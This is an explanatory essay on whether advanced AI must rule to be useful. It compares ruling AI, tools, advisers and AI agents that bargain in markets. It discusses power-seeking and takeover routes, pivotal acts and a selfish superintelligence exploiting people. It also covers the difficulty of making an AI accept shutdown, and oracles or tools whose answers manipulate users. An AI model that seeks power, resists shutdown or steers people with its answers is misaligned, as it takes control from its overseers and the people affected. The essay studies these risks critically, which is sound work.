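# Does advanced AI need to rule to be useful? AI as ruler, tool, adviser and market designer

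## What it means for an AI to rule, to advise or to structure a market

Writers on artificial intelligence disagree about how much power an advanced AI system would need to secure a good future for people. Some hold that it would need decisive economic or political power, because only a system that can enforce its decisions could end arms races and contain dangerous technology. Others hold that people could get most or all of the benefit while keeping the power to decide, by using systems that predict, carry out bounded tasks, advise institutions or help people strike bargains. Both camps use words such as "agent", "tool" and "control", but not always in the same sense.

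### One task, four arrangements

Suppose a city council has promised to reduce air pollution from diesel lorries on residential streets and a factory at the edge of town. An advanced AI could help in at least four ways.

The AI could set the rules and enforce them. It fixes a limit for every street and chimney, changes the limits when the wind shifts, fines drivers and shuts down the factory's furnaces. The council still meets, but it cannot reverse any of this, because permits, fines and traffic lights all run through the AI and the staff who knew the old system have left. A ruling AI, in this sense, is one whose decisions on economic or political matters take effect and cannot be overruled by people in practice, even if they have a veto on paper.

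The AI could instead only report what would follow from each policy. If a council officer asked about a diesel ban, a road charge and a night-time delivery scheme, it would forecast the pollution, illness and cost to firms under each. Such a system is a tool AI, a term that Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, brought into the debate. It computes an answer or a plan, reports it, and leaves any action to people.

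An adviser goes further and recommends a policy to the council, which keeps the right to decide. To rank one policy above another, the system must weigh the effects on a child with asthma against those on a shopkeeper waiting for deliveries, whereas a forecast can list both without comparing them. The council may not see how the system weighed them.

In the remaining arrangement, every resident and firm has an AI agent that bargains for them, and nobody picks the level of pollution. Seb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind and writes in a personal capacity, describes this in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. The agent of a family whose child has asthma broadcasts a high price for diesel vehicles entering the street. A delivery truck's agent compares this "clean air fee" with the cost of another route and either pays or goes round. If a neighbour is in labour and needs the fastest way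 to hospital, the agents drop the price to zero or below to clear the road. When the factory wants to emit more, the agents of 10,000 residents can immediately form a coalition and name a single price for their consent.

This is market-structuring AI, which designs the rules of exchange, or bargains for people within them, without choosing the outcome. Courts still have to make the haulage firm pay the fee its agent agreed to. Somebody also has to decide beforehand whether residents have a right to clean air or firms have a right to pollute, since that determines who pays whom. Krier leaves that decision to existing law and democratic politics.

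The scheme draws on the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that a polluter and a neighbour could reach a private deal without regulation if bargaining were cheap and easy. It is usually neither, and Alex Obadia's February 2026 programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA lists the obstacles: finding the right people, negotiating terms and enforcing the agreement. Economists call these transaction costs. Shahidi and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect AI agents to reduce them dramatically in digital markets, where an agent can search, negotiate and buy on a person's behalf.

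An agent is an AI that takes actions over many steps towards a goal. Its principal is the person or body on whose behalf it acts, such as the family, the haulage firm or the council in the example. Alignment is the match between what an AI pursues and what its principals, or people at large, want. Principals and people at large can want different things. A factory's agent that bargains hard and cleverly for the right to emit more is well aligned with the factory but may be badly aligned with the town.

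A real city would probably mix these arrangements, using one system to make forecasts, another to draft a by-law, and agents to bargain over the use of the kerb. People keep the final say in every arrangement except rule by AI.

### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

The philosopher Nick Bostrom offers an older classification in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about AI far more capable than people. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts on its own in the world to pursue aims that may be long-range. The city's forecasting system is an oracle. A system that is told to "cut pollution by a third this winter", controls the traffic lights until spring and then stops is a genie. A system that looks after the city's air indefinitely, on its own initiative, is a sovereign.

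Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 15*, a reading guide to the relevant chapter, notes that an oracle may be a tool with no goals of its own or a goal-directed agent whose only permitted action is to answer. It adds that the distinction between a genie and a sovereign is slight, since a command can be broad enough to keep a genie busy for years.

More importantly, Bostrom remarks that each type could more or less emulate the others. If someone asks an oracle every second for the best setting of each traffic light and wires its answers to the lights, the oracle is running the traffic. A genie ordered to do nothing but answer questions becomes an oracle. A sovereign whose one lasting aim is to obey its owner's commands behaves as a genie. The types could therefore ultimately achieve the same things, but they are different approaches to keeping a powerful system under control, so the choice between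 them is about safety.

Even the safety ranking of oracles, genies and sovereigns is less obvious than it seems. An oracle looks safest, and Bostrom makes a good argument that anyone who wants to confine a genie tightly might do better to use an oracle instead, denying it access to the world and asking it for blueprints. But an oracle that works exactly as intended can still serve a bad purpose, and with either an oracle or a genie, a great deal may depend on the person who controls it. A sovereign need not depend on that person's character, but people have to get its goals right in advance because it does not wait for permission.

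Bostrom suggests that a genie or sovereign might describe what it is about to do before doing it. Grace doubts that this preview would catch the worst errors. The system could not describe the whole future in a short conversation, so it would have to choose which features of its plan to mention. It could flag those it suspects people will dislike, but if it is wrong about what people value and does not know where it is wrong, it may never mention the fatal detail.

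### Acting alone and holding authority

An AI can be a "sovereign" in Bostrom's sense without ruling anyone, although the word suggests a ruler. Grace notes that an AI with an office job and no ambition to control the world would qualify. The term conflates how independently a system acts with how much authority it holds, which should be kept separate in this debate.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's designers intend it to operate without user involvement. They distinguish five levels by the user's role. An operator plans the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the planning and can take over the agent's work at any time. A consultant gives feedback and direction to an agent that leads. An approver gives or withholds consent, and an observer only monitors. They show how a developer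 could build an agent at different levels using the same model and software tools, even for the same request, a report on the economic effects of generative AI. On this view, autonomy is a design decision, and a very capable system can have little of it if it must consult its user before each action.

A system's authority depends on how much it decides in other people's lives and how hard it is for them to decide otherwise. A useful test, from *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), is whether anyone retains authority over the system's pursuit of its goals. A so-called autonomous car is not autonomous in this sense, because its owner sets the destination and can override the trip. The paper treats owning a system, or even being able to switch it off, as falling short of authority over what it does. That seems right for the city, whose council does not control traffic policy merely because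 it could cut the power to its traffic system and cause gridlock.

A system can be high on either scale and low on the other. Suppose the city passes a by-law that the factory must close on any day for which a model forecasts pollution above a limit. The model only sends one number each morning, and people lock the gates, but that number determines whether several hundred people work that day. An adviser can have the same power without a by-law if the council adopts every recommendation because no member can follow the reasoning. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a scenario in which whole states are in this condition by about 2049, with democratic procedures continuing while power moves to the systems that generate the recommendations. Economists would say that such a council has kept formal authority, the right to decide, but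 lost real authority, the effective control over decisions.

Feng and colleagues describe the opposite case, an agent that can use only a calculator and runs all day in the background, doing large numbers of sums without supervision. It is highly autonomous but decides nothing important. The truck's agent in Krier's example is more capable but hardly more powerful. It may make thousands of deals without consulting anyone, but it does so within a budget and the law, and the firm can replace it. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), a study of supply chains, likewise warns against equating delegated decision authority with autonomy.

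Requiring a person to approve every action lowers a system's autonomy, but it does not reduce the system's authority if the person approves everything.

### Three routes to rule

An AI could come to rule by seizing power against the wishes of the people who built it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, set out the usual reasoning, which owes much to the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Resources, continued operation and freedom of action are useful for many goals, so a highly capable agent whose goals conflict with human interests might try to gain control over its surroundings, even without hostility towards people. They add that this does not show that every capable AI must seek power or resist intervention. Whether an AI does so depends on the system and the constraints around it.

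People could also hand power to an AI, either deliberately, by voting to put it in charge of the city's air for good, or gradually. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes an economy in which labour's share of income falls towards zero while people stay well off through capital ownership, redistribution or a basic income. AI systems make a growing proportion of economic decisions, and general prosperity hides the change. This can happen without any system rebelling. Delegation alone does not amount to rule, however. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people who delegate a great deal may still have effective decision rights, the option of replacing the system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. On their account, the loss of power becomes permanent only when people have no realistic way to reverse it.

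The third possibility is that people rule through an AI that obeys them. The AI may be perfectly aligned with its principals, but the principals themselves are the problem. A mayor with an obedient system that can run the police, permits and payroll no longer needs the cooperation of officials who might refuse an unlawful order. Although the system is the mayor's tool, its decisions are as final for everyone else in the city as those of an AI that had seized power for itself. One route can also lead to another, because a small group that takes over this way must trust its AI a good deal and has fewer people left to monitor it.

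All three can produce a concentration of power, in which a small number of people, organisations or AI systems gain control that others cannot check or reverse. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) calls the extreme case a singleton, meaning a world order with a single decision-maker at the highest level that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain. A world dictatorship would be a singleton even without AI, and a democratic world republic might be. A singleton could also leave most things alone. Bostrom allows for a superintelligent machine that enforces a few background conditions, such as security, and is otherwise almost undetectable. The AI that runs one city's air rules that city but is not a singleton. A pivotal act is a single decisive action, made possible by advanced AI, that removes the danger from everyone else's AI, and the actor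 might or might not go on to rule.

### How far agents have come by late 2026

AI agents now do substantial work alone, mostly where a machine can check the result. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, estimated that its agents finished 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help in October 2026, up from 23% in March. The company cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate (Infobae, 2026, *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas*). Tests that the evaluation organisation METR published on 20 November point to the same unevenness. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports continued exponential gains on some capabilities and weaker results on judgement. It also reports that AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who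 found none of them useful. METR's earlier investigation of the AI developer Anthropic found that human researchers were still in control and AI worked largely as their assistant, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The same article mentions several hacking incidents this year that autonomous agents drove.

### Where the views part

People who agree on all these definitions can still disagree about which arrangement to want. Their differences come down to five questions.

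- Would competition between firms and between states push people to turn tools and advisers into agents that no longer wait for them?
- When an adviser knows far more than the council it serves, does the council still decide?
- Could a central AI planner obtain the knowledge it needs, when much of that knowledge lies with millions of separate people and shows only in what they choose?
- Can people contain catastrophic dangers, such as an engineered pathogen, without an AI that rules?
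- Who gains power under each arrangement, and could anyone else take it back?

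## The case for an AI that rules

Hardly anyone fully defends rule by AI, and the writers with the best arguments for it have large reservations. Their arguments are still the main reason to doubt that tools, advisers and markets would be enough. The safety argument is that someone has to be able to stop every dangerous AI project, and perhaps only a very powerful AI could. The welfare argument is that people govern themselves badly, and a wiser system might govern them better.

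### The argument from safety

Bostrom argues in his note on the singleton that a single decision-maker at the top "would solve certain fundamental coordination problems that may be unsolvable" among many independent powers. For example, two states in an arms race may both prefer to stop, but neither can safely stop alone. His other cases include a race to colonise space that burns up resources everyone might have shared, a small group that gets a decisive technology first and uses it against the rest, and evolutionary pressures that lead to a world nobody wants. A singleton could prevent all of these because nobody could defy it.

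Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applies similar reasoning to AI itself in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He expects that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to do so, because suitable chips are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing the algorithms. If the big developers all agreed to hold back, they would only delay this, unless hardware and software progress stopped worldwide. He argues that a careful developer who builds something weak and safe does not help either, because this does not stop a rival laboratory from destroying the world six months later.

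The argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Advanced AI will let some actors do harm to everyone that nobody can undo.
2. The number of such actors will grow as hardware and know-how spread.
3. Existing institutions cannot stop all of them, and a single failure is enough.
4. Only a decision-maker with decisive power could stop all of them.
5. An aligned AI would do this better than any human body.
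6. Therefore a safe future requires an aligned AI with decisive power.

The first three are forecasts, and the figures of two years and five actors are Yudkowsky's own estimates. The vulnerable world hypothesis is that some future invention may make mass destruction easy. It extends the same worry from AI to technology in general.

The first four premises give a reason to want a singleton, but not to put an AI in charge of it. A democratic world republic could fill the role. Bostrom thinks even a shared moral code could, if its followers were numerous enough, favoured one another, and could detect and punish people who broke it. The argument for putting an AI in charge therefore depends on the fifth premise. Its defenders can argue that a human agency able to police every computer on Earth would need a vast staff of inspectors and would attract people who wanted to misuse it. An AI might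 not need the staff. Bostrom also warns against assuming that a singleton would have the faults of large bureaucracies, such as rigidity, micromanagement and a habit of expanding their own powers.

This comparison is not quite fair, because it assumes the AI is aligned but takes human institutions as they usually turn out. A world government assumed to be incorruptible would do well too. The useful comparison is between the AI and the institution that people could actually build in time, and it gives the premise much less support.

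### Decisive power, used once

The conclusion does not specify how long the AI must hold its power. *AGI Ruin* calls for a "pivotal act", which could in principle be over quickly. *Pivotal act*, an entry in the online alignment reference work Arbital, explains that researchers first used "pivotal" for events that decided the outcome, whether good or bad. By late 2021 they had narrowed the term to good events, which secure a win or make one much more likely.

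Yudkowsky's usual example is to burn all GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He does not recommend this, but offers it as a mild overestimate of how powerful an act would have to be to prevent anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. He argues that a much weaker act would not work, because the rival developers do not want to be stopped and are about as capable as the people who want to stop them. To make the difference, an AI would have to find something those people could not find themselves. He argues that people therefore could not have the AI write out a plan for them to check before carrying it out, because a plan whose effects they could fully follow would not be powerful enough.

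A pivotal act requires far less of an AI's values than permanent rule does. The AI has to complete one enormous task without killing everyone and then stop, as Bostrom's genie does. It needs no view on taxation, schooling or the good life. Yudkowsky, the writer most closely associated with pivotal acts, says in *AGI Ruin* that he would accept a system with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He does not propose starting with a ruler, because he thinks a first attempt cannot produce an AI fit to run the future indefinitely. He considers a limited system that accepts correction somewhat less hopeless, though he still calls it "lethally unworkable".

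It is less clear that the power would stay temporary. If an AI burned every GPU in the world, engineers could still build new factories. Someone would then have to destroy the new GPUs, and anyone able to keep doing so would have standing power over the world's chip makers. The people who gave the original command would also be able to impose their will on everyone for a while, and they might not want to give that up. A lasting change, such as giving every country a reliable defence against hostile AI, could avoid both problems, but that is harder than destroying hardware.

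Critics also object that no single act has ever rescued the world in this way. *Pivotal acts means something specific* answers that artificial general intelligence would be new, so the modest effects of earlier technologies are a poor guide to its effects. That weakens the objection, but novelty isn't evidence that anyone could carry out such an act. Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, prefers "pivotal processes", in which many institutions work towards the same security over time.

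### The argument from welfare

Someone who thought the danger exaggerated might still want a ruling AI, on the following grounds:

1. People and their institutions often decide badly, even by their own standards.
2. Much of this comes from ignorance, haste, self-interest and failure to coordinate.
3. A sufficiently capable AI that cared about people would suffer less from these faults.
4. Advice would not secure the benefit, because people can ignore it.
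5. Therefore people would live better if the AI's decisions were final.

The first premise is hard to dispute. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky recalls how recently black Americans had to ride at the back of the bus, and asks which of today's ordinary practices later generations will see as a crime. His candidates include keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school. An AI that only carried out what people want today would preserve whichever of these errors they have not yet noticed.

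A supporter can add that nobody is fully sovereign now. Governments forbid adults from doing many things to protect others, and courts can declare a person unfit to manage his own affairs. On this view, a ruling AI would only replace one source of restraint with a better one, and it might leave people freer, since a more capable guardian could safely allow more.

The fourth premise is the weak point. If the city council ignores excellent advice about diesel lorries, its residents breathe worse air than they need to. But removing the power to refuse would not necessarily make them better off, because that power also protects them when the advice is bad. Benefits don't usually depend on compulsion either. If an AI found a cure for asthma or designed a better planning procedure, people could adopt it voluntarily. Advice does fail in coordination problems, where everyone would gain from a rule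 but each gains more by breaking it. People then need a rule that somebody enforces, but it need not come from an AI. Taken alone, the welfare argument therefore supports a very good adviser better than it supports a ruler.

### What a benevolent ruler would try to do

Both arguments assume that the AI has the right goals. The best-known attempt to define them is coherent extrapolated volition, from Yudkowsky's 2004 essay of that name. Under this proposal, an AI would act on what people would want if they knew more and thought longer.

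Yudkowsky begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would satisfy his request but defeat his purpose, so in Yudkowsky's terms Fred's decision is for A but his volition is for B. An AI would do the same for harder questions, working out what Fred would choose if he knew more and had more time to think. It would leave out desires he disowns, such as an urge to kill a neighbour he hates, if he believes that hatred never justifies killing. It would also model how people influence one another as they mature, and then look for the wishes that these improved versions of everyone share.

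Yudkowsky names three ways the extrapolation can go wrong. "Spread" is unpredictability in what a person would come to want. "Muddle" is self-contradiction. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is today. Agreement depends on the strength and clarity of preferences as well as the number of people who hold them, so a weak, muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. The AI should also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, so that objections carry extra weight. While writing, Yudkowsky came to treat the weighting rules as possible features of a later world instead of fixed parts of the starting process.

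He calls the process an "initial dynamic", meant to find out what arrangement people would want and not to govern for ever. The answer might be a legislature, a constitution, a different AI or nothing at all, in which case the system shuts itself down. If people chose to live under the system, he would expect it to set a few background rules that anyone could learn, without managing individual lives. He concludes that humanity would never hand its destiny to an external god.

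That conclusion is too generous. The process decides what sort of government the world will have, and living people cannot reverse its answer by objecting. An AI with that power rules, even if it uses the power only once and then dissolves itself.

### Disagreement about what is good

People disagree about religion, liberty, animals and much else, so calling a ruler benevolent does not settle whose view it should follow. Yudkowsky wants the AI to act only where people's wishes cohere and to leave options open elsewhere. If humanity's wishes turn out too chaotic to extrapolate, he wants the attempt to fail visibly and safely.

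Yudkowsky defends the approach with a thought experiment. Suppose that al-Qaeda's programmers were building a superintelligence and sincerely feared making a mistake. An outsider would advise them to consult wiser versions of themselves, and to include all of humanity in case they were wrong, rather than write their own creed into it. Yudkowsky thinks the same advice applies to him. This is a good argument against programmers imposing their own principles, but it cannot show that people's extrapolated wishes agree on enough to guide a ruler. He also concedes that different starting definitions might lead to different end points, each the best by its own standard. He would accept any of them that is pleasant to live in, but a devout person might not accept a pleasant world without her religion.

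Some moral choices must be made before an AI extrapolates anyone's wishes. A six-month-old baby, considered alone, may have no wish to become an ordinary adult, and an AI that followed the baby's volition might turn it into something else. Yudkowsky expects most people to want babies to grow into adults, and he would let the majority decide. That seems sensible, but it means someone has decided in advance that other people's wishes may shape the baby's life.

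A defender of AI rule can fall back on a much more limited ruler whose only aim is to prevent extinction. Nearly everyone shares that aim, which removes much of the disagreement, but people can still differ sharply on how to achieve it. To prevent an engineered plague, for example, the AI would have to decide how closely to watch biologists and how much useful research to forbid for a small reduction in risk. Even a good decision might lack legitimacy if nobody had consented to it. A ruler with wider aims would also need knowledge that it may have no way to collect.

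### Mistakes that nobody can correct

Bostrom himself raises the most serious objection to a singleton, which is that "all the eggs are in one basket". When a single country adopts a ruinous policy, its rivals can overtake it or intervene, its people can emigrate, and its reformers can copy better ideas from more successful neighbours. A bad singleton has no rivals or neighbours, and Bostrom thinks it might last for ever if its surveillance and mind control were good enough to suppress challenges from within. He suggests that a good singleton could reduce the risk by deliberately maintaining a variety of societies inside it, but this safeguard depends on the singleton being good.

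Letting people correct the AI would guard against mistakes in its aims, but the AI would then no longer rule. If the city council can reverse the AI's traffic rules in practice, the AI is a powerful official who works for the council. If the council cannot reverse them, a mistake in the AI's aims will remain.

Yudkowsky's process is supposed to avoid the dilemma by anticipating complaints. "If we scream, the rules change", and if people would predictably scream later, the rules change now. But the AI decides which screams count, and it can discount a protest that it expects the protester to regret. Yudkowsky holds that no human should claim to act for Fred once Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees. He makes an exception for a superhuman system, because it isn't kind to grant someone a foolish wish that kills him. The exception is reasonable if the system understands Fred correctly,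 but Fred needs to be able to correct the system when it doesn't.

People could also inspect the outcome in advance. Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge", a tolerant and broad-minded person who looks at the future the AI plans and approves or rejects it. But he notes that someone from 1800 would be horrified by much of the year 2000, including things that most people now regard as progress. A judge who vetoed whatever horrified him would therefore block moral improvement, but if he learned to distrust his horror, he might approve a disaster.

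A more promising reply is to give the AI final power over one matter, such as dangerous AI projects, or for a fixed period, and keep it correctable in everything else. This gives up much of the original claim, and it requires an AI that actually gives up power when it is supposed to. That is hard to ensure because almost any goal is harder to achieve once the agent pursuing it is off. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says his institute tried and failed to find a coherent formula for an agent that would let people shut it down but wouldn't try to cause the shutdown.

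The defender's last reply is that extinction is irreversible too. That is true, so the two risks have to be compared. Suppose that a bad ruler and an AI catastrophe would be about equally terrible, and that a good ruler would certainly prevent the catastrophe. A ruling AI is then the safer choice only if it is less likely to turn out bad than a catastrophe is to happen without it. Both chances depend on how hard alignment is. If it is very hard, other people's AI systems are dangerous, but the ruler probably is too. If it is easy, the ruler would probably be good, but accidents with other systems would also be rare, and the remaining risk would be mostly deliberate misuse. The case for rule is therefore strongest when alignment is moderately hard, so that one careful group can align its AI and many careless or hostile groups cannot or will not.

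### What a selfish ruler would do

How much harm a bad ruler would do depends partly on what it could gain from its subjects. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, models a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc to make paperclips. People produce the zinc. No government can punish the AI, and its subjects have nowhere to flee. In each period, it can buy the zinc, tax it or steal all of it.

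Let *S* be what the AI gains in the first period by stealing everything. People who have lost everything have little reason to keep producing, so in each later period it gains only a smaller amount, *s*. If it taxes instead, it leaves them enough to make production worthwhile and gains *T* in every period. If it buys at the market price, it gains *E*. Thompson assumes that *S* > *T* > *s* > *E*, so the AI never buys, since it always gains more by taxing.

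The choice between taxing and stealing depends on patience. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the value the AI puts on a gain in the next period relative to the same gain now. Taxing for ever is worth *T*/(1 − δ), and stealing is worth *S* + δ*s*/(1 − δ). Taxing is at least as good when

δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

The right-hand side is what the AI gives up today by taxing instead of stealing. The left-hand side is the discounted value of the future output it would lose by stealing. If stealing everything yields 100, taxing yields 40 a period and the ruined economy yields 10 a period, the AI taxes as long as δ is at least two-thirds. If taxing yields only 15 a period, δ has to be at least about 0.94.

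This is the economist Mancur Olson's account of predatory government, in which a secure autocrat has an "encompassing interest" in his subjects' output. Thompson expects an AI to be more patient than a human autocrat, since it has no natural lifespan and can keep copies of itself. He warns that trying to make AI safer by making it short-sighted could backfire, because an impatient ruler plunders. But even a long-lived AI would have good reason to take everything now if it expected a rival to displace it next year.

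Thompson adds that the AI might commit to a fixed tax schedule or a cap on its share, so that people would invest more. But nobody in the model can punish the AI, so nobody could enforce the promise. Competition protects people somewhat better. If they can move to another AI's territory, the local AI has a reason to take less, though whether it does depends on the same inequality. Yudkowsky rejects this hope in *AGI Ruin*, where he predicts that superintelligences would cooperate with one another and leave people out. Thompson allows for such collusion, which would put people back in the same position as under a single ruler.

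He also considers an AI that has only one chance to take anything. People can then refuse to produce more than they need to survive. The AI cannot steal zinc that people have not produced, so if it is patient enough, it pays for the zinc in advance.

These results count against the assumption that a misaligned ruler must destroy humanity, but they do not describe a future anyone would choose. Thompson accepts that the patient ruler might be a slave-owner who supplies food, education and health care only because healthy, educated slaves produce more.

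Even this limited protection requires people to be worth taxing. Thompson argues from comparative advantage that the AI might be better than people at making zinc but would leave that work to them, because its computing power would be worth more on harder problems. This argument has some merit for the near future. AI Impacts' *A TAI which kills all humans might* argues that an AI that suddenly killed everyone in a society like today's would probably doom itself as well. But comparative advantage does not ensure that people produce more than the land, energy and materials they use would yield if the AI used them instead.

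Now suppose that, after seizing everything, the AI could run the mines with machines and gain *R* in each later period instead of *s*. If *R* is greater than *T*, seizure brings it more in the first period and in every later one, so it seizes no matter how patient it is. An economy in which labour's share of income falls towards zero would move towards this case.

Thompson considers an AI that does not need human inputs. He suggests that it would have little reason to steal, and that if its activities harmed people as a side effect, they might pay it to stop, provided that the deal was easy enough to define and enforce. To pay it, people would have to own something that the AI wanted and could not more easily take or make for itself.

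## The case for an AI that only predicts and answers

If a ruling AI has the wrong aims, nobody can correct it. An AI that never acts seems to avoid this problem, because people would only ask it what is likely to happen or which plan would work best, and would ignore any answer they distrusted. But they may have to rely on a system that knows far more than they do, and its answers can change what they do. Supporters of this approach therefore have to explain why the answers would be honest.

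### Karnofsky's tool

The best-known early proposal comes from Karnofsky's 2012 *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, which criticised the charity now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute wanted to work out in advance which goals a superintelligent AI could safely pursue. Karnofsky imagined that it had succeeded, that 100 of the world's most able and experienced people had checked the argument, and that somebody then switched the system on. He put the chance of disaster above 90%, because complex plans usually fail when people cannot test and adjust them.

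His alternative was tool AI. Both a tool and an agent first compute, from a fixed set of data, which action would maximise some quantity. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool shows the user the action, its likely results and other actions that score well. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and displays the best one, and a driver who dislikes it can change the settings or take another road. The program may misread a request and rank the wrong route first, but it has no goal that deceiving the driver would advance.

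Karnofsky distinguished his tool from earlier ideas about oracles. He read a paper by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom as describing an oracle as an agent with its own drives, which people keep in a box and question. A tool would have no drives, so it would not need a box. He also thought a tool could handle work that seems to require an agent. If it needed more data, it could tell people what to collect and why. If people used it to improve its own design, they could stop after a set number of rounds and have another tool. It could even help them find safe goals for an agent, if they still wanted one.

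### When people carry out a dangerous plan

Yudkowsky answered in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* that most of the difficulty is hidden in the step of explaining a plan to the user. Suppose a tool reports that a certain DNA sequence will produce a protein that cures cancer. People may be unable to confirm that the protein will fold as predicted, but they could still test it in a laboratory, so this example is less worrying than it sounds. A plan to restructure the world's banks is harder to check, because nobody could fully test it without carrying it out.

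A designer might therefore ask the tool to choose only plans that people can understand. The tool then has to choose an explanation as well as a plan, and it needs a standard for doing so. Yudkowsky borrows a commenter's example, in which a patient asks a system for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system replies that the patient will soon die, and that this report is 99.999% reliable. The patient then commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost. The system chose its answer for this effect, even though the patient was free to ignore it.

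Other standards fail differently. A system that selects reports that lead to good results may tell people something false because believing it makes them act well. One that selects reports that make people happy may persuade them to take drugs. Yudkowsky argues that the builders of a tool would need much the same skills and insights as the builders of an agent. He does not claim that any one of these failures is certain, or that a tool is the wrong design.

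Armstrong is more critical of tool AI in *Tools versus agents*. A tool asked to prevent human suffering might list many ways of killing or lobotomising everyone before it listed a cure. That list would still be useful, because the designers would see the mistake and correct it. But a real plan would consist of steps such as funding a certain laboratory, emailing a politician and running some code. Readers could not tell from the steps whether they led to a cure or a massacre, so they would depend on the tool's summary. They also could not train the tool by picking the best summaries, because they would not know what the plans would do.

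Needing people to cooperate rules out some terrible plans. If a plan began with killing named people one by one, its users would stop after the second death, so the plan would fail and score badly. Armstrong infers that the highest-scoring plans would be ones nobody wants to stop until it is too late. Under these plans, people would also tend to return to the AI for more advice, because a superintelligent AI is one of the best resources a plan can use. He concludes that a tool is only slightly safer than a free agent, and that an oracle is the more sensible choice.

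This conclusion depends on what the program scores, as some of Armstrong's readers pointed out in comments. A program can score each plan by what would happen if people carried it out, and then report the scores. Persuasive wording in the report doesn't raise those scores. If the program instead scores each possible report by what would happen after people read it, the report's persuasiveness affects its score. Karnofsky had the first kind of program in mind, and Armstrong the second. A developer who rewards a system for answers that people like moves it towards the second kind, even if everyone still calls it a tool.

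### Forecasts that change the result

A system that reports only a probability can still influence events. Suppose a city council asks it whether a local factory will close this year, and publishes the answer. The factory buys its materials on credit. If the published probability of closure is below 50%, its suppliers keep lending and the true probability is 20%. If the published figure is 50% or more, they demand cash and the true probability rises to 95%.

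Both 20% and 95% are then correct forecasts, since each becomes the true probability once people have read it. Suppose the developers train the system to reduce its squared error, counting closure as 1 and survival as 0. A forecast of 20% gives an average squared error of 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16, while a forecast of 95% gives 0.95 × 0.05² + 0.05 × 0.95² = 0.0475. Even though nobody gave the system a goal concerning factories, it does better by announcing the forecast that ruins the factory, because a nearly certain closure is easier to predict.

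The essayist Gwern, whose *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that agents will outcompete tools, lists this among the dangers of oracles. An oracle's answers might also manipulate users into asking easier questions.

One remedy is to score the system only on forecasts that stay sealed until the event is over, since nobody reacts to a forecast they have not read. Researchers call such a system a counterfactual oracle. In the factory example it would forecast 20%. But some sealed forecasts are useless once people read them. Suppose a traffic jam has a 90% chance of happening if drivers expect clear roads, but only a 10% chance if the published probability is 50% or more, because many then stay at home. If the council published the sealed forecast of 90%, the chance would fall to 10%. No published figure would be right, and even the closest, 50%, would be 40 points too high.

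### How Scientist AI would produce an answer

Yoshua Bengio, scientific director of the Montreal nonprofit LawZero, proposes Scientist AI, a predictor whose training would give it no reason to steer people. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) traces the danger to how developers train current systems. A language model first learns to imitate human writing, and may also learn to imitate human drives such as self-preservation. Developers then reward it for answers that evaluators prefer, which selects answers for their effect on the reader. Bengio and colleagues call the result "implicit agency", goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified.

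Their process starts by separating facts from claims. A record in the training data counts as factual only if it reports a direct measurement, the output of a computation or a proven statement. Almost everything else is recorded as a statement that a certain source made at a certain time. A web page that says the Earth is accelerating upwards becomes "the Flat Earth Society stated this in 2025", which is true whether or not the Earth is accelerating upwards. In the city, a sensor reading would be a fact, but the factory owner's assurance that his emissions are legal would be recorded only as his statement.

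For every such claim, the system must also estimate whether the claim is true. The council can then ask whether the emissions are legal, as well as what people say about them. Outside mathematics and science, however, nearly all the data are claims, so the system would get little direct practice with facts. Bengio and colleagues expect it to learn anyway, because one underlying fact can explain many people's statements more simply than a separate explanation for each. They treat this as an assumption that experiments should test. They do not guarantee that the system would find moral truth, so the council could not rely on it to settle how much a child's asthma should count against a shopkeeper's deliveries.

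The predictor then learns to give the probability that a statement is true in a given context. Its target is the Bayesian posterior. Calculating this means starting with a probability for every candidate explanation of the world, usually favouring simpler ones, and raising or lowering each according to how well it fits the data. The exact calculation is far too large for any computer, so the predictor approximates it. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if it reports this probability regardless of what effects its answer will have. An honest predictor can still be wrong if the data are poor.

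The predictor can answer directly or reason through intermediate possibilities generated by a component called the Explainer. Suppose the factory has a 30% chance of losing its main customer. Its chance of closing is 70% if it loses the customer and 10% if it doesn't. The overall probability of closure is then 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 28%, and the predictor should also give 28% when it answers directly. Training penalises differences between the two answers. People can also check the intermediate steps.

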